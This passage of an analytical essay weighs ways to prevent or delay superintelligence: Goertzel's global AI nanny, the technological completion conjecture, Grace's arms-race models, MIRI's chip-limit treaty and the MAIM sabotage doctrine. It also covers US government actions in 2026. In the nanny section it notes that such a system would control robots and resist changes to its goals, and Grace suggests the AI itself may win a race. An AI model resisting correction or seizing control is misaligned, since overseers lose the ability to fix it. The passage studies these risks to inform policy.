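1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good singularity.
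5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He doesn't like the idea much himself. He calls it odious, but says the same of government, which he thinks people need anyway.

Ben Goertzel's symposium article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents the nanny as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about. It also allows for a nanny that holds back the singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise. Whether the nanny is temporary or permanent matters for Chalmers's forecast. A nanny that ruled for 200 years would defeat the step from AI+ to superintelligence, which Chalmers expects to take decades. But if people launched it in 2100, it would give up control by 2300, and superintelligence could still arrive "within centuries".

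Chalmers thinks the idea deserves serious consideration, but a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. He expects that by the time someone has built a nanny at level *n*, an ordinary AI will exist at level *n* + 1, making the nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he doubts that such coordination is feasible. A single breakaway project could also lead to a worse outcome than if nobody had tried to build a nanny.

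Goertzel considers the danger of a rival more intelligent than the nanny. He compares the nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, who would notice what the chimps were working on. This works only if the nanny is in place before its rival, and Chalmers argues that it probably won't be. A nanny one level behind its rival might still win if it had more computers and robots and the backing of the law, but governments would have to provide these and hold back every other project until the nanny was ready. Goertzel accepts that his plan needs either closer cooperation between the most powerful governments than exists today or one party that installs the nanny without asking permission. If governments can cooperate that well, they may be able to enforce a ban without a nanny. The nanny's main advantage over a ban is that governments would need to cooperate only until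 it was finished.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised another difficulty in 2012, that making a nanny safe might require solving most of the problems of making superintelligence safe. Goertzel's best answer is that a nanny doesn't rapidly improve itself, so its makers needn't work out how to preserve its goals through radical changes. That removes one hard problem, but the makers would still have to give it the right goals to begin with, which include judging what a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew the facts. A mistake would be hard to correct in a machine that controls the world's robots and resists changes to its goals. Goertzel considers the possibility that someone finds a fatal flaw just after the launch, but he offers no remedy.

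He also expected the first advanced AI to have goals that its designers had written down explicitly. He conceded that it would be harder to make a nanny from a system its designers barely understood, such as a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading models learn their behaviour in training, so in this respect they are closer to the harder case.

### Does every possible technology arrive?

Goertzel's first premise resembles a more careful claim by Bostrom, the "technological completion conjecture", which he proposed in 2009 and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. Because this condition concerns development in general, the conjecture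 implies that a ban on one technology will eventually fail if research continues elsewhere.

Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, thinks people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than people commonly suppose. She believes concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed a number of valuable technologies. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

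Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but Grace says nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

None of these cases refutes the conjecture. The ban on strep A trials ended, penicillin arrived, and "eventually" allows any delay. This also makes the conjecture very hard to test. Even if a ban lasted a thousand years, Bostrom could still be right, though Chalmers's forecast would have failed long before.

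Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless, and her evidence counts against doing so. A government that gained 30 years for safety research would have achieved a good deal, even if the conjecture were true. But her examples give little reason to expect prevention to last for the centuries that Chalmers allows.

### When is it a race?

Grace uses some simple games to question the West Point consensus's assumption that AI is an arms race. In one, two players have ten units of wealth each, and building weapons costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes the other's ten units and comes out nine ahead. If both build, each loses one. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

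Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that building destroys everything, whether one player builds or both do. A player who builds alone can expect to lose one unit, so it is better to abstain if the other player abstains. If the other player builds, a player loses ten units by abstaining and an average of only six by building, so each player should do whatever the other does. If both players were certain that building would destroy everything, neither would have a reason to build.

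With these payoffs, players should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent and never if it is above 90 per cent. In between, they should copy each other. Grace points out that she made the numbers up and that extinction isn't just ten times as bad as bearing the cost of the research. If each player loses 100 units from destruction instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 8 per cent. She reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which is around that threshold.

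However, treating destruction as a worse outcome makes no difference once the other player is building, because the danger then exists anyway. Joining in is still the better choice at any risk below 90 per cent, provided that a second project doesn't add to the danger. So the cadets could be right about a United States that stops alone while a determined rival continues, but wrong about two governments that can each see the other has stopped.

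Racing isn't always best, even against a determined rival. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed, and assumes that half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. She then imagines a rival that puts no effort into safety. In one version, AI that doesn't share its makers' goals has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely to use its victory badly. The best response is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe system.

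In a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) adds that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She also responds to the claim that the United States would slow down if it weren't for China. If that is true, she argues, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree.

### A treaty or a threat

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories did not pause. Two proposals from 2025 rely on governments instead.

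The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips where inspectors could monitor them. Hutter expected faster computers to be harder to stop than research, but inspectors can count chips and visit data centres more easily than they can track research ideas.

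The treaty's limit on chips is low so that cheating takes a long time. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 16 hidden chips would take about five years to reach the limit on training computation, but 1,600 would take only 18 days. Better algorithms would also make cheating faster. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a tenth, 16 chips could do five years' work in six months. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, but this ban is much harder to verify because inspectors can't detect such research from a building's electricity use.

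The treaty could also fail if one of the two leading powers never joins. MIRI admits that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If a country builds anyway, the draft allows members to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, force.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how the threat of sabotage could deter states without a treaty. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. States would watch one another through espionage, and each would have to know roughly what the others won't tolerate.

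States have a motive to carry out such threats. As thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it, even if it poses no risk of extinction. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states stay competitive in AI while deterring one another from a sudden bid for dominance, not that they stop AI research in general. A slower advance that alarmed nobody could still lead to superintelligence.

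The threat of sabotage also has to be very reliable. In Grace's ordinary arms race, a successful lone builder gains nine units and one whose project is sabotaged loses one. A builder who sees no danger in AI would be deterred only if sabotage worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Spies would have to find the project early enough, which might be difficult if the important advance were an algorithm rather than a huge new data centre. If the intelligence explosion took months, they would have little time to be sure what they had found. A mistake might start a war over an ordinary research project. If that war became nuclear, it could stop AI, but it would count as a disaster rather than as successful prevention.

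The proposals differ most in what they require of governments that distrust each other. MIRI wants these governments to let inspectors in, which would give each side some assurance that the other had stopped. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to rely on spies and threats of sabotage. Their plan is easier to begin, since a state can prepare to sabotage its rivals without their agreement, but a government under that threat has good reason to hide its best work.

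### Government action in 2026

The US government showed in 2026 that it could act quickly against an AI company. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

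The power used here was over products. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for less than three weeks, but withdrawing a model doesn't erase it or stop its developers from using it to build the next one. It could also free some of the computers that had been serving customers. A long ban on sales would slow research more, because it would cut the income that funds research. To prevent AI+, though, a government would have to control what laboratories train and study, including systems they never intend to sell.

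There is less sign that the US government wants to do that. In September it and AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors might discover a dangerous project, but that would not give them the authority to stop it. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). So far the West Point prediction looks right about the government's will, whatever its reasons.

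Antitrust law may discourage companies from agreeing to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The lawsuit doesn't show that the companies agreed on anything, or that a court would forbid it if they did. But the risk of being sued gives each company a reason to avoid an agreement that would let it slow down without falling behind. A waiver could remove some of that risk, and even a government that opposes strong regulation could grant one, since it would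 allow companies to slow down without requiring them to.
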